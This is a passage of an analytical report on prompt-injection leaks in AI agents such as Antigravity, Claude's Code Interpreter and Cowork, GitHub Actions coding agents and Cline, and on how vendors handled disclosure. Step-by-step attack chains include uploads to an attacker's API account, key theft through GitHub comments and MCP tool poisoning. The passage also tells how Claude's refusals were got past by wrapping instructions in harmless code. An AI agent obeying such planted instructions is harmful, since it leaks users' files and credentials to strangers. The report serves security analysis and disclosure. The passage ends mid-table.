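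Companies that buy Antigravity through Google's business service get a separate set of controls. Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings* gave these defaults in August 2026:

| Setting | Default | Consequence for a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Browser access | Off | Blocks the route PromptArmor used |
| MCP servers | Off | Keeps out text from services such as Linear that arrives through them |
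| Files outside the working folder | Denied | Protects other projects, but not keys inside this one |
| Terminal commands | Always proceed | The agent can run commands without asking |
| Sandbox | Off | Commands run with the developer's ordinary access |
| Logs of prompts and answers | Off | The company may have no record of how a leak happened |

Google now closes two of the main routes by default for these customers, an improvement on the launch version. The terminal remains the weak point. An administrator can limit the browser agent to approved addresses, but terminal commands can also contact websites, and the list doesn't apply to them. Closing this gap requires another setting, either the sandbox or a review of each command.

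Google has kept changing the product quickly. Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which summarizes Google's own notes, lists a permissions picker on 12 October and a notice about third-party tools on 28 October. On 9 November Google added an approval step before the browser agent downloads a file. The summaries do not mention image loading, but they omit most individual fixes, so it is unclear whether that leak still exists.

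### Claude's file uploads

In 2025 Anthropic let Claude's Code Interpreter, a sandbox hosted by Anthropic where Claude runs programs, connect to the internet. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* noted that network access was on by default on certain plans. The default setting, "Package managers only", used a list of allowed sites that looked much safer than Google's. It was meant to let Claude download standard software components while blocking most other sites.

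The first entry on the list of allowed domains was api.anthropic.com, the address through which other programs use Anthropic's services. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explained how an attacker could use it:

1. The attacker opens an Anthropic account and obtains an API key for it.
2. The attacker hides instructions and the key in a document, and the victim asks Claude to summarize the document.
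3. Claude follows the instructions and saves some of the victim's data to a file in the sandbox. Rehberger's demonstration used the victim's last conversation, which Claude could find through its new memory feature.
4. Claude runs a short program that uploads the file to Anthropic with the attacker's key.
5. The file appears in the attacker's account.

Each upload could hold up to 30 megabytes, enough for thousands of pages of text, and the attacker could repeat the upload. Spelling out a secret one picture at a time could extract only a few characters per request.

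The network filter checked which server Claude was contacting, but not whose account would receive the data. All of Anthropic's API customers use the same server, and the key sent with a request determines which account it belongs to. The filter therefore did not distinguish requests with the victim's key from requests with the attacker's key, so allowing Anthropic's domain let data be sent to anyone who could open an Anthropic account.

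Other companies' lists of trusted domains have failed for the same reason. OpenAI trusted Microsoft's storage domain, where attackers could rent space. Superhuman, which makes an email application, allowed its AI assistant to load pictures from docs.google.com. Willison reported in January 2026 that PromptArmor had found an attacker could send other people's emails to a Google Form on that domain. Superhuman, which could change its list but did not own the domain, treated the leak as a high-priority incident and fixed it.

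Anthropic had more options than Superhuman because it ran both the sandbox and the service that received the files. Rehberger proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. That would have stopped this attack and left the API available for the user's own work. It would not have helped if another site on the list also accepted data from strangers, which Rehberger thought quite possible.

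Claude's training made the attack harder to develop, but no fixed rule enforced its refusals. The first attempt succeeded, but Claude then refused repeatedly, particularly when it saw an API key in plain text. Rehberger eventually got past the refusals by surrounding the harmful instructions with harmless code.

### An hour to close, five days to reopen

Rehberger reported the leak on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, which handles such reports for Anthropic. The report was closed an hour later, with a reply that classed the leak as a model safety issue and explicitly outside the program's scope. OpenAI had used the same classification in 2024, when he reported that web pages could write to ChatGPT's memory.

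The leak depended both on Claude obeying a bad instruction and on a network rule that Anthropic had written and could change without retraining the model. Rehberger objected that the classification accounted only for the first cause, and published the findings without the working attack text.

On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that leaks of this kind were within scope and that the report should not have been closed, which it blamed on a problem in its process. It did not say when the route would be closed. This correction was clearer than Slack's in 2024, since Slack never publicly acknowledged its earlier refusal.

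Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that someone could trick Claude into sending data from a conversation or a connected service to an outsider, and it advised users to "monitor Claude while using the feature and stop it" if it used data unexpectedly. The warning described the general risk accurately but did not mention that the setting named after package managers also let Claude upload files to a stranger's Anthropic account.

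### The same route in Claude Cowork

In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, a version of Claude that does office work in folders on the user's computer. It runs inside a virtual machine, a separate simulated computer with restricted network access. On 14 January, Willison (2026) reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that PromptArmor had found a way to send files out through the Anthropic API, which was again on the list of allowed domains.

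PromptArmor demonstrated the leak with a folder of confidential property appraisals and loan estimates. The user connected the folder to Cowork and uploaded another file, which contained hidden instructions. Cowork then sent files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that this required no further approval from the user.

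Anthropic had been on notice for eleven weeks and had accepted in October that this type of leak was a security matter, yet it released a new product with the same vulnerability. The new product also had access to more sensitive material than a conversation with Claude, which may contain little of value. A folder of loan documents, for example, almost certainly contains valuable information.

Anthropic had told Cowork's users to "avoid granting access to local files with sensitive information". PromptArmor cited this advice as its reason for publishing, and pointed out that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organize their desktops. Few people could identify the sensitive files on their desktop before asking Cowork to organize it.

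Apostol reported on 16 January that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was deploying updates to Cowork's virtual machine. With those updates, at least part of the remedy would depend on Anthropic's software rather than the user's judgment. But an announced update is weaker evidence than a tested repair, and Apostol still described the flaw as unfixed.

### How much the user had chosen

A disclaimer that makes users responsible for how they configure a tool is fair if they knew about the risk, made a real choice and could have chosen something safer. The three products only partly meet these conditions.

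| Product | Warning | Default | Safer choice | Limit of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity at launch | A notice during setup that data could leak | The agent decides when to ask; webhook.site allowed | Approve each command and leave the browser tools off | MCP tools and the tool for reading web addresses needed no approval |
| Claude's Code Interpreter, October 2025 | A note in the documentation | Network access on for certain plans; Anthropic's API allowed | Turn the network feature off | Claude can no longer download software components |
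| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Advice to keep sensitive files away | Anthropic's API allowed | Connect only harmless folders | Removes much of the reason to use Cowork |

Users could know that a leak was possible, but they could hardly have known how it would happen. A developer who read Antigravity's settings would have seen that the agent could not open files on the private list, and would have had no reason to suspect that it could print them with a terminal command. Someone who saw "Package managers only" would reasonably have expected that Claude could not send a document to another customer. These settings gave less protection than their names implied, so users could not have accepted the risks that the settings appeared to remove.

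Developers also had little choice about whether to trust a project in Antigravity. Microsoft's editor, on which Google built Antigravity, prompts users to say whether they trust the people who wrote a project, and it remains useful if they say no. Mindgard found that saying no in Antigravity left the AI chat loading forever, so developers who wanted to use the product for its advertised purpose had to declare trust before examining the code.

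Both companies relied on users to watch the agent. Antigravity's Agent Manager makes this harder because it lets a developer run several agents at once and check on them later. PromptArmor thought it extremely implausible that people working this way would review every action. Claude's uploads are also hard to watch, since a short program can finish before a person understands what it does.

Other products already had safer designs. Embrace The Red noted that GitHub Copilot could show developers what an MCP tool had returned and let them decide whether the model should see it. Rehberger thought the protections missing from Antigravity would be relatively simple to add. Google has since added several of them, which supports his view.

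### The case for leaving decisions to the owner

The vendors still have a serious argument that restrictions make agents less useful. In a Hacker News discussion of the Antigravity leak, Willison explained that an agent with terminal access is far more useful because it can run its own code to see whether it works. But that code can also read files, so a rule that applies only to the agent's file-reading tool will fail. Another participant argued that an agent that asks before every step is hardly an agent, and a third had found such tools nearly useless if they needed permission for everything.

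No vendor can draw up a list of safe websites that suits everyone. Developers need documentation, code libraries and discussion forums, and strangers can post on many of these. One participant observed that a strict list would have to exclude GitHub and Wikipedia. A vendor also cannot tell which of a customer's folders are confidential or whether a connector leads to a public forum or a private archive, so some decisions about trust have to stay with the customer.

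Owners can also limit the damage from a stolen key, whichever route the attacker used. Willison recommends giving coding agents only keys to test accounts with strict spending limits. Neither Google nor Anthropic could arrange this on a customer's Amazon account.

This argument justifies asking the owner to choose folders, connectors and keys, but it does not cover webhook.site or uploads with a stranger's API key. Google chose the default sites for its browser agent, and Anthropic wrote the rule that allowed uploads regardless of whose account would receive the file. Very few developers would have missed webhook.site if Google had left it off the list, and those who needed it could have added it themselves. Limiting uploads to the user's own account would have inconvenienced even fewer people, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to let Claude send files to someone else's account.

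Several participants in the discussion suggested a compromise in which the agent acts freely inside a sandbox that contains only the files it needs and can reach only approved sites. Anthropic had built most of this for Claude, but the leak went through the one part of the boundary that Anthropic trusted because it was the company's own. Google added a sandbox to Antigravity after launch, and in August 2026 business customers still had to turn it on.

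## Coding agents in GitHub Actions: bounties without advisories, 2025–2026

Agents in GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automatic jobs, often run with nobody watching, whereas a person using Antigravity or Claude Cowork can at least try to watch the agent. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called Comment and Control, which made agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal the secret keys they ran with. All three companies had paid for the reports, but none had issued an advisory or a CVE. Two months earlier, an unknown attacker had published a tampered release of the coding tool Cline, using a key that very probably leaked through the same type of agent.

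### Automatic jobs that hold keys

GitHub calls an automated job a workflow. Developers use workflows to test proposed changes, sort new issues or publish a release overnight. Each workflow runs on a temporary machine, and the project's maintainers can give it secrets, such as the key for publishing their software. Events in the repository start workflows, and strangers can start some of them by opening an issue or a pull request.

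An agent in a workflow needs a key to its model provider's service and usually a GitHub token for posting its results. If it can also run commands, it can use them to read these credentials. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows started by an outsider's pull request, but Guan notes that some projects override this. A workflow that answers public issues can have access to the project's secrets without such an override.

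### Comment and Control

Guan first tested Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for finding security flaws in pull requests. Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University on Google's Gemini CLI Action, which handles routine coding tasks, and GitHub's Copilot Agent, which writes code for issues that developers assign to it. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes a common pattern:

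1. A maintainer adds the agent to a project and supplies its keys.
2. An outsider writes instructions into a pull request title, an issue or a comment.
3. The agent reads this text as part of its task.
4. The model follows the instructions and uses the agent's tools to find the keys.
5. The agent puts the keys in a comment, a job log or a pull request on GitHub, where the outsider reads them.

The name is a pun on "command and control", the servers attackers use to direct hijacked computers. The attacker needed no such server here, because they could send the instructions and receive the keys through GitHub.

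Posting the text was enough to start the attack with Anthropic's and Google's tools, but a maintainer first had to assign the issue to Copilot Agent. Guan hid the instructions in an invisible comment, as in the earlier CamoLeak attack, so the maintainer saw only a harmless request.

Copilot Agent also had three protections that the other two products lacked. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's own post, explains how each one failed:

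- GitHub removed keys from the process in which the agent ran commands, but other processes on the same machine still held them.
- A scanner checked the agent's changes for keys in their usual format, but the agent had encoded them.
- A firewall blocked most outside connections, but it had to allow GitHub itself, and the keys left in an ordinary pull request.

The maintainer chose which events started the agent and which secrets it received. The agent's maker decided which commands the agent could run, and GitHub published the result. In the Copilot attack, GitHub also made the agent.

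### Three bounties and three partial fixes

| Product | Known dates | Severity | Bounty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Reported October 2025, paid November 2025 | 9.4 out of 10, critical | $100 | One command blocked, security notes added to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | Made public 15 April 2026 | No rating reported | $1,337 | New warnings in the model's standing instructions |
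| Copilot Agent | Paid March 2026 | At first "known issue", no significant risk | $500 | Further restrictions under study |

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, Anthropic first asked whether the method could also steal GitHub tokens, then raised the report's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 after confirming that it could. Its fix blocked only the command Guan had used to list the keys. The agent kept its other tools, and Guan pointed out that another command could obtain the same information. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack should still work in principle with different wording, but had not attempted a full bypass of the fix.

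Anthropic also told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". This was candid, and it meant Anthropic was not claiming that the component could resist such attacks. But the tool reviews proposed code for security problems, and on a public project that code often comes from strangers. A maintainer could easily assume the tool was safe to use on suspicious submissions.

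The $100 bounty looks strange beside a severity rating of 9.4, but it does not prove that Anthropic considered the flaw trivial. A severity score estimates the damage from a successful attack, while a bounty depends on the program's rules and on which products it covers. The public learned of both figures from Guan.

Google paid the most, but its reported change was the easiest to bypass. Google added "guardrail prompts", which tell the model to be careful with outside text. The agent kept the same tools, so its safety still depended on the model following Google's warnings instead of the attacker's instructions.

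GitHub initially closed the report it received, saying the issue was known and that it could not reproduce the attack. Guan responded with excerpts from Copilot's code, which showed that GitHub had tried to hide these keys from the agent. GitHub then reopened the report and paid, but called the flaw a "previously identified architectural limitation". Invariant Labs had made a similar argument about GitHub's MCP server, where the leak also involved Anthropic's application. Copilot Agent's runtime belonged to GitHub alone, so GitHub did not need another company's help to redesign it. Since GitHub already knew about the limitation, it could have warned customers before Guan's report.

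### Users on older versions

A workflow normally specifies which version of an outside component it uses. Careful teams often "pin" an exact version so that nobody can slip altered code into their builds. But a pinned workflow keeps running the old code until a maintainer updates the pin, and the maintainer needs a reason to do so.

Security scanners compare the software versions a company uses with public catalogues of advisories and CVEs, and raise an alert when they find a match. The Next Web reported that none of the three vendors had issued an advisory or a CVE, so scanners had nothing to match. Anthropic's revised documentation could help new users, but people who had installed the tool months earlier had little reason to read it again.

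Pinning matters less for Copilot Agent, because GitHub supplies and updates its software, but those customers still needed a warning. Guan advised them to check old issues assigned to Copilot for hidden text. A project that found any would also need to replace its keys, because a software update doesn't invalidate stolen ones.

### The CVEs behind the August 2026 headlines

Google published a public notice soon after Guan's post, but about other flaws. Its advisory of 24 April 2026, reproduced in OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, credits researchers at Novee Security and Pillar Security. It covers two weaknesses in Gemini CLI, the program that Google's GitHub Action runs:

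- In automatic jobs, the program trusted whatever folder it was working in and loaded settings from it. An outsider could include a malicious settings file in a pull request and run code on the machine.
- In "yolo" mode, which lets the agent act without asking for approval, the program ignored detailed limits on its commands. A customer who had allowed one harmless command had in effect allowed all of them, and planted text in an issue could take advantage of that.

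In August, Novee presented its research at the Black Hat security conference. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reported that Novee had found critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and linked Anthropic's fixes to CVE-2026-54316. Google's flaw is CVE-2026-12537. Both CVEs date from June, according to the official records, *Claude Code* (CVE Program, 2026) and *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (CVE Program, 2026).

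| | CVE-2026-54316 | CVE-2026-12537 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude Code | Gemini CLI and its GitHub Action |
| Published | 23 June 2026 | 24 June 2026 |
| First fixed version | 2.1.163 | 0.39.1, or 0.1.22 for the Action |
| Severity, current scoring system | 6.0, medium | 10.0, critical |
| Severity, older scoring system | 9.1, critical | 7.8, high |
| Known attacks at publication | None | None |

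The older scores come from Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* and *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), a page by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Google's April advisory gave its flaws 10.0 even under the older system. A company that repairs only critical flaws immediately might therefore treat the flaws in either product as urgent or not, depending on which score its software displays.

Neither CVE covers Comment and Control. The Claude Code CVE concerns Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Claude Code could open any page there without asking permission, including files an attacker had uploaded. Because Hugging Face counts downloads, planted instructions could make Claude encode a secret in its choice of files to download, and the attacker could read the secret from the download counts. Trusting all of Hugging Face was the same mistake as trusting windows.net or webhook.site.

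The CVE entry also covers much less than the attack Underhill described, in which an issue led to code running on Anthropic's machines and the theft of GitHub and Anthropic keys. Anthropic released several patches during that disclosure, but the entry describes only the leak through Hugging Face. Google's CVE likewise covers the malicious settings file but omits the prompt injection described in its advisory. That omission matters less because version 0.39.1 fixed both problems.

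Even narrow CVE entries spread quickly. The Nixpkgs security tracker's *Claude Code* (2026) shows that maintainers of a Linux software collection recorded the Claude Code flaw. On 29 June, five days after Google's CVE appeared, the United Arab Emirates' cybersecurity council issued a warning, *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google Gemini CLI* (2026). Comment and Control had no CVE for these organizations to pass on.

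The June flaws also weaken the argument that customers were to blame for unsafe settings. Google had recommended a strict list of permitted commands for workflows that sort public issues, but its own program did not enforce that list in yolo mode. Claude Code's access to Hugging Face bypassed limits that customers had set on its tools. Customers could not have discovered either flaw by reading their settings, so they depended on the vendors to tell them.

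According to Underhill, Novee found the flaws in the three vendors' own repositories, which were running default configurations. GMO Flatt Security separately found that one mode of Anthropic's Claude Code Action did not check whether a person or an automated account had triggered it, and used the issue-sorting workflow in Anthropic's own repository as an example. Microsoft (2026), which owns GitHub, reported on 5 June that the same Action could expose secrets when it processed issues. If the vendors' own engineers ran exposed workflows, outside maintainers could hardly have been expected to recognize the risk.

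OpenAI's Codex could carry an attacker's instructions from one stage of a job to the next through a file the agent could edit. OpenAI protected its own repository by separating the stages, and it documented the file as untrusted. Customers with similar workflows had to separate the stages themselves.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant with more than five million self-reported installations in code editors. Developers can also install a command-line version from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude answered new issues. They let any GitHub user trigger it and allowed Claude to run commands.

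The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, showed how an issue could lead to a malicious release:

1. An outsider opens an issue with instructions in its title.
2. Claude follows them and runs the outsider's code. The workflow has few permissions and cannot publish anything.
3. The code overfills the project's cache, where GitHub stores files to speed up later jobs. GitHub deletes the genuine files, and the code puts altered ones in their place.
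4. The nightly release workflow loads the altered files, which can then steal Cline's publishing keys.

Willison (2026) explains that the two workflows stored files in the cache under the same name, so the release workflow used the altered files as its own. GitHub had made this easier on 20 November 2025, when it began deleting old cache files as soon as a project exceeded 10 gigabytes instead of once a day. The keys for Cline's nightly test releases could also publish its regular releases.

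Khan tested the planted text on a copy of Cline's repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran the command in every attempt. The same model had resisted attacks best in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Khan did not say how many attempts there were, so the two results cannot be compared numerically. But the competition generally required the model to do something harmful and hide it, whereas Khan's text asked for what looked like routine preparation for the job. A low failure rate in a competition is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in a workflow like this one.

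### Thirty-nine days without an answer

Khan's warnings and the attack overlapped:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| 8 January | Khan writes to a Cline developer and gets no reply |
| 18 January | Khan messages Cline's chief executive and gets no reply |
| 28 January | An unknown user opens an issue with planted instructions in Cline's repository |
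| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release workflow fails in unusual ways |
| 7 February | Khan emails again and receives only a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw, and Cline removes the workflow |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that Cline's keys still work, and Khan passes this on |
| 11 February | Cline says it has replaced all publishing keys |
| 17 February | The attacker publishes a tampered version of Cline's command-line tool |

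Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes of Khan's publication, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026). If it had removed them at any time in the 27 days between Khan's first report and the attacker's issue, there would have been no agent to act on the planted title.

Cline's second mistake was to delete the wrong npm key and leave the exposed one active. It checked its work on npm's token page for organizations, which showed no active keys but omitted the exposed one. On 11 February, Cline told Khan that users did not need to do anything and called its slow response to the original report "unacceptable". After the attack six days later, it admitted that Khan had been right to doubt the key replacement.

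### What the evidence shows about the route

Cline has confirmed that strangers could exploit the workflow and that someone used an exposed npm key to publish the tampered release. The evidence linking the two is circumstantial. Michael Bargury's *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise* identified the issue of 28 January, whose title used the same approach as Khan's public test and pointed Claude to the attacker's code. Khan noticed that the workflow failures a few days later had traces typical of Cacheract, a tool Khan had released to demonstrate cache attacks.

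Prompt injection was very probably how the attacker got in, but the theft of the key remains an inference. The evidence is consistent, and no other explanation is as convincing. However, a program that the attacker's code downloaded had disappeared before Bargury could examine it, and nobody has identified the attacker. Khan wrote that the person who published the release was "presumably" the one who had exploited the workflow.

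Khan's research may have helped the attacker. Bargury concluded that the attacker found Khan's public test before Khan published the full description. In a statement quoted in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Khan later said that the testing took place on a copy of Cline's repository, not on the original. But the test text was visible on GitHub while Cline left the real workflow running.

### About 4,000 downloads

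The tampered version, 2.3.0, was on npm for about eight hours before Cline marked it as withdrawn. It matched the previous release except for one added instruction, which installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent that appeared in PromptArmor's tests of link previews. The tampering did not affect Cline's editor extensions.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reported about 4,000 downloads. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) soon presented that figure as a count of machines. The two differ because one machine can download a package several times, and many downloads go to temporary machines in automated builds. Microsoft observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026). The uptick confirms that the release reached real computers, but nobody has published a count of them.

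The harm appears to have been modest. Likhith warned that OpenClaw runs a permanent background service that could give an attacker lasting access. But Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News that the tampered package did not install or start that service, and he rated the overall impact as low. The added instruction only installed OpenClaw, which is consistent with Plate's account. Cline found no evidence that users' data had leaked.

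Cline's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), also rates the severity as low. OSV also lists the release under *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026). Both descriptions are defensible, because the attacker took over a trusted product to install unwanted software but chose software that did little on its own. The attacker could have used the same key to deliver a program that stole passwords, and Cline's safeguards would not have prevented it.

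### What Cline, Anthropic and npm did

As the deployer, Cline made the decisive choices to let strangers start the agent, allow it to run commands and ignore Khan's reports. Once the harm was public, Cline was more open than the larger companies in the Comment and Control dispute. It published an advisory with the affected version and instructions for removing OpenClaw, then a post-mortem describing its failures in detail. The advisory did not mention prompt injection or Khan's earlier warnings, so users had to read the post-mortem to learn how the attacker had probably obtained the key.

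Anthropic supplied the model and the Action that connected it to GitHub. Cline had to set a special option to let users without write access start the agent, which is a good argument for placing most of the responsibility on Cline. But Anthropic offered an option that let anyone on GitHub start an agent that could run commands, and its model followed the planted text. Khan's timeline records no contact with Anthropic, and Cline's fixes required no change from Anthropic.

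The registry, npm, belongs to GitHub. Likhith's monitoring system flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, because earlier versions had come from Cline's automatic release process with a cryptographic record of their origin, and this one had not. Npm had accepted it because the old key was still valid. Npm could have refused a manual upload for a package that normally used the automatic process, but Cline could also have turned off publishing with such keys. Cline, not npm, withdrew the release, revoked the key, and then required releases to come through the automatic process.

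### The argument over quiet fixes

Companies have a reasonable case for fixing prompt injection flaws quietly. A CVE usually identifies a safe version, but Anthropic and Google had only made the attack harder. If they had published an advisory recommending an upgrade, users could have concluded that a tool was safe to use on strangers' text when it was not. A permanent warning in the documentation is more accurate in that respect. If companies issued a CVE for every wording that worked against a model, the catalogue would also fill with entries that nobody could act on. The Next Web noted that the industry had no established way to disclose such flaws.

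Vendors can also point to the lack of known attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of either June CVE, and Guan's attack was a demonstration. Publishing a method can also cause harm, as the Cline attacker's use of Khan's test suggests. A company that expects to need several rounds of fixes has good reason to keep the details private until the first round is ready.

The evidence on attacks is weaker than it looks. CISA made both entries within about half an hour of the CVEs' publication, so they reflect only what was known then. Guan also showed that keys could be leaked through job logs, which maintainers rarely read, without any visible trace in the pull request. If customers do not know to check those logs, the absence of reported thefts is weak evidence that none took place.

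In November 2025 Anthropic paid Guan, and a month later Cline gave Claude access to commands in a workflow open to the public. There is reason to doubt that an advisory on the security reviewer would have made Cline more cautious. According to Khan, the security company Aikido had already publicly described the exact mistake in Cline's setup, and Cline then ignored five weeks of direct warnings.

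Still, most of the objections to notice concern how much detail to publish and how to word it. A company can warn customers without publishing the attack, and say that an update reduces a risk without claiming to remove it. Google's April advisory came close to this. It named the affected versions, explained that planted text could lead to code execution, and told customers who had pinned an older version to upgrade and review their settings. Anthropic could have published a similar notice in November 2025, when it blocked the command. It had changed the product, the flaw had a critical rating, and a known group of users was on older versions. The notice could have advised them to remove command access from any agent that reads strangers' text.

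## What studies of many vendors found, 2025–2026

The companies in the disputes so far had flaws that attracted researchers and publicity, so they may not be typical. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 covered more vendors. One examined the published reporting rules of 264 AI companies, and the other three attacked products or their components and recorded how the makers replied. Few companies had written rules about prompt injection, and many that received a report considered it outside their program or someone else's responsibility. The studies used different attacks and counted different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

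### The published rules of 264 AI vendors

A disclosure policy tells outside researchers where to report a flaw, which flaws the company wants to hear about and whether it pays for reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, chose companies from nine AI product categories kept by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and in security.txt files, a standard place for a website's security contact. They sorted every statement about AI flaws by the type of flaw and whether the company accepted reports of it. The data run to August 2025.

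Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no public way to report a flaw. Another 40% offered rewards, and most of the rest accepted reports without paying. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. The share was 48% among model providers and much lower among companies that build applications on other firms' models. A researcher who finds a leak in such an application may not know which model it uses or which company to tell. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward these reports to the model provider or name the provider publicly.

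The policies treated some flaws much more favorably than others:

| Type of flaw | Policies that include it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented information) | 1 | 6 |

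A single leak can belong in more than one row, because prompt injection describes how an attack works and unauthorized access to data describes its result. Four policies excluded prompt injection, but none excluded unauthorized access to data, so a researcher may get a different answer depending on which one their report emphasizes. This ambiguity affected Rehberger's reports about ChatGPT's memory and Claude's file uploads, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs first classed as model safety issues.

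The reasons vendors gave for excluding AI flaws applied to all types, not only prompt injection. Eight wanted proof of a real effect on security. Seven said the model was behaving as expected, in effect telling reporters in advance that the behavior was intended. Five cited problems that nobody could reproduce consistently, four considered the risk low, and two, including OpenAI, said they could not directly fix such problems.

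Vendors can reasonably ask for proof of an effect, because a model that only says something odd has not leaked anything. Their argument that the behavior is expected is weaker, because a vendor can block a leak without changing the model, as the repairs to ChatGPT showed.

### What a policy leaves out

A company can fix flaws that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had patched a flaw that let planted text run code on a user's computer, though its policy didn't mention AI. Piao and colleagues counted 115 vendors whose policies didn't mention AI. For 49 of them, a bug bounty platform's reporting form offered categories for AI flaws, but researchers could not tell whether the company would accept such a report.

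A vendor's written policy is also a poor predictor of how it handles reports. Piao and colleagues placed Google and Anthropic among the nine most supportive vendors because their policies welcomed AI reports and explained how to submit them. Yet both companies at first turned away the reports about Antigravity and Claude's file uploads. The policies also don't describe companies' internal testing, and ten of the vendors ran private programs whose rules only invited researchers could see.

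Some of the study's historical dates may also be unreliable. Piao and colleagues report that Asana, which makes project-management software, added a note on prompt injection to its policy in 2020. That date is probably wrong, because Willison did not coin the term until 2022. The error would not affect the 2025 totals.

### Email agents

An email agent can search a user's mailbox, summarize messages and send replies, so an attacker may need only the user's email address to reach it. In *Control at Stake*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on such agents and reported the results to the agents' makers. A 2026 revision, retitled *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, used newer models and a different attack.

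In the revised attack, the hostile email imitates a technical notice from the mail system. It reports a fault, such as a failed delivery, and says that forwarding a private message will fix it. An agent that doesn't check with the email provider may treat the fault as real and try to fix it before continuing with the user's request.

Wu and colleagues tested prompt injection by email on 63 real applications, each connected to Gmail and run with six different models. All 378 combinations leaked a planted billing email, after an average of 1.84 attempts. The researchers repeated each attack until it worked, so this result does not mean that every hostile email succeeds. In a separate controlled test, 73.5% of attacks succeeded. Of the 63 real applications, 57 acted without asking the user for confirmation.

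The researchers informed 67 vendors. Sixty-three make email applications, and four make frameworks, which are code libraries for connecting models to tools.

| Vendors | Contacted | Acknowledged the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | 4 | 4 |
| Email applications | 63 | 18 |
| Total | 67 | 22 |

The reports led to 16 CVE numbers, but the flaws were still unrepaired when the revision appeared, so Wu and colleagues withheld the numbers and the names of the affected applications. That was sensible, since a list of unpatched email agents would help attackers, but it also prevents customers who read the paper from finding out whether their own product is affected. In the Comment and Control dispute, by contrast, vendors changed their products without issuing CVEs.

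Application makers had at least one promising defense, a prototype by Wu and colleagues that queries the email provider to verify the claimed fault, then checks whether the proposed action fits the user's task. It stopped all 480 attacks in their test, while generic warnings to the model barely reduced the attacks' success rate. But the same team designed the attack and the defense, so an attack that does not rely on a false technical notice might still get through.

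### How a poisoned tool works

In the email study, the attacker had no control over the agent's tools. In tool poisoning, which Invariant Labs described in April 2025, the attacker runs one of them. An MCP server tells an agent what its tools do by sending a short description of each, and the framework copies these descriptions into the model's context. The person who runs the server can put instructions there:

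1. A user connects an agent to an honest server that can read files and send web requests. The user also connects a second server, which supposedly provides weather reports.
2. The second server's operator has hidden instructions in the description of its weather tool.
3. The framework passes the descriptions from both servers to the model.
4. The user makes an ordinary request. The model follows the hidden instructions and uses the honest server to read a private file and send it to the attacker.

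*MCP-ITP* (2026) studies attacks in which a tool's poisoned description changes how an agent uses other servers' tools. The poisoned tool, such as a weather tool, may never run. A user who reviews each action would then see only calls to familiar tools.

The attacker can also wait until the user has approved a harmless tool and then change its description, which security researchers call a "rug pull". According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, the protocol has no built-in way to check whether a tool has changed since the user approved it.

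### The test of 12 frameworks and 18 models

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), both of the software company Dynatrace, tested whether frameworks do anything to stop such attacks. In July 2026, they ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, using 11 frameworks and, for comparison, a direct connection to the models. They count the direct connection as a twelfth framework, which gives a total of 9,720 test cells.

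Each test connected the agent to an honest server and a malicious one, and gave it a folder containing a planted secret. The researchers then made a harmless request. They looked for evidence in the agent's own record of the tools it had called and in the log of a separate web server that stood in for the attacker's. The web server's log matters because earlier studies often counted an attack as successful if the model wrote the harmful command, even if no software carried it out.

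After leaving out 505 cells with errors or unsupported models, Shaikh and Montaruli counted 2,113 successful attacks, or 22.9%. The strength of the evidence varied:

| What the researchers confirmed | Cells | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|
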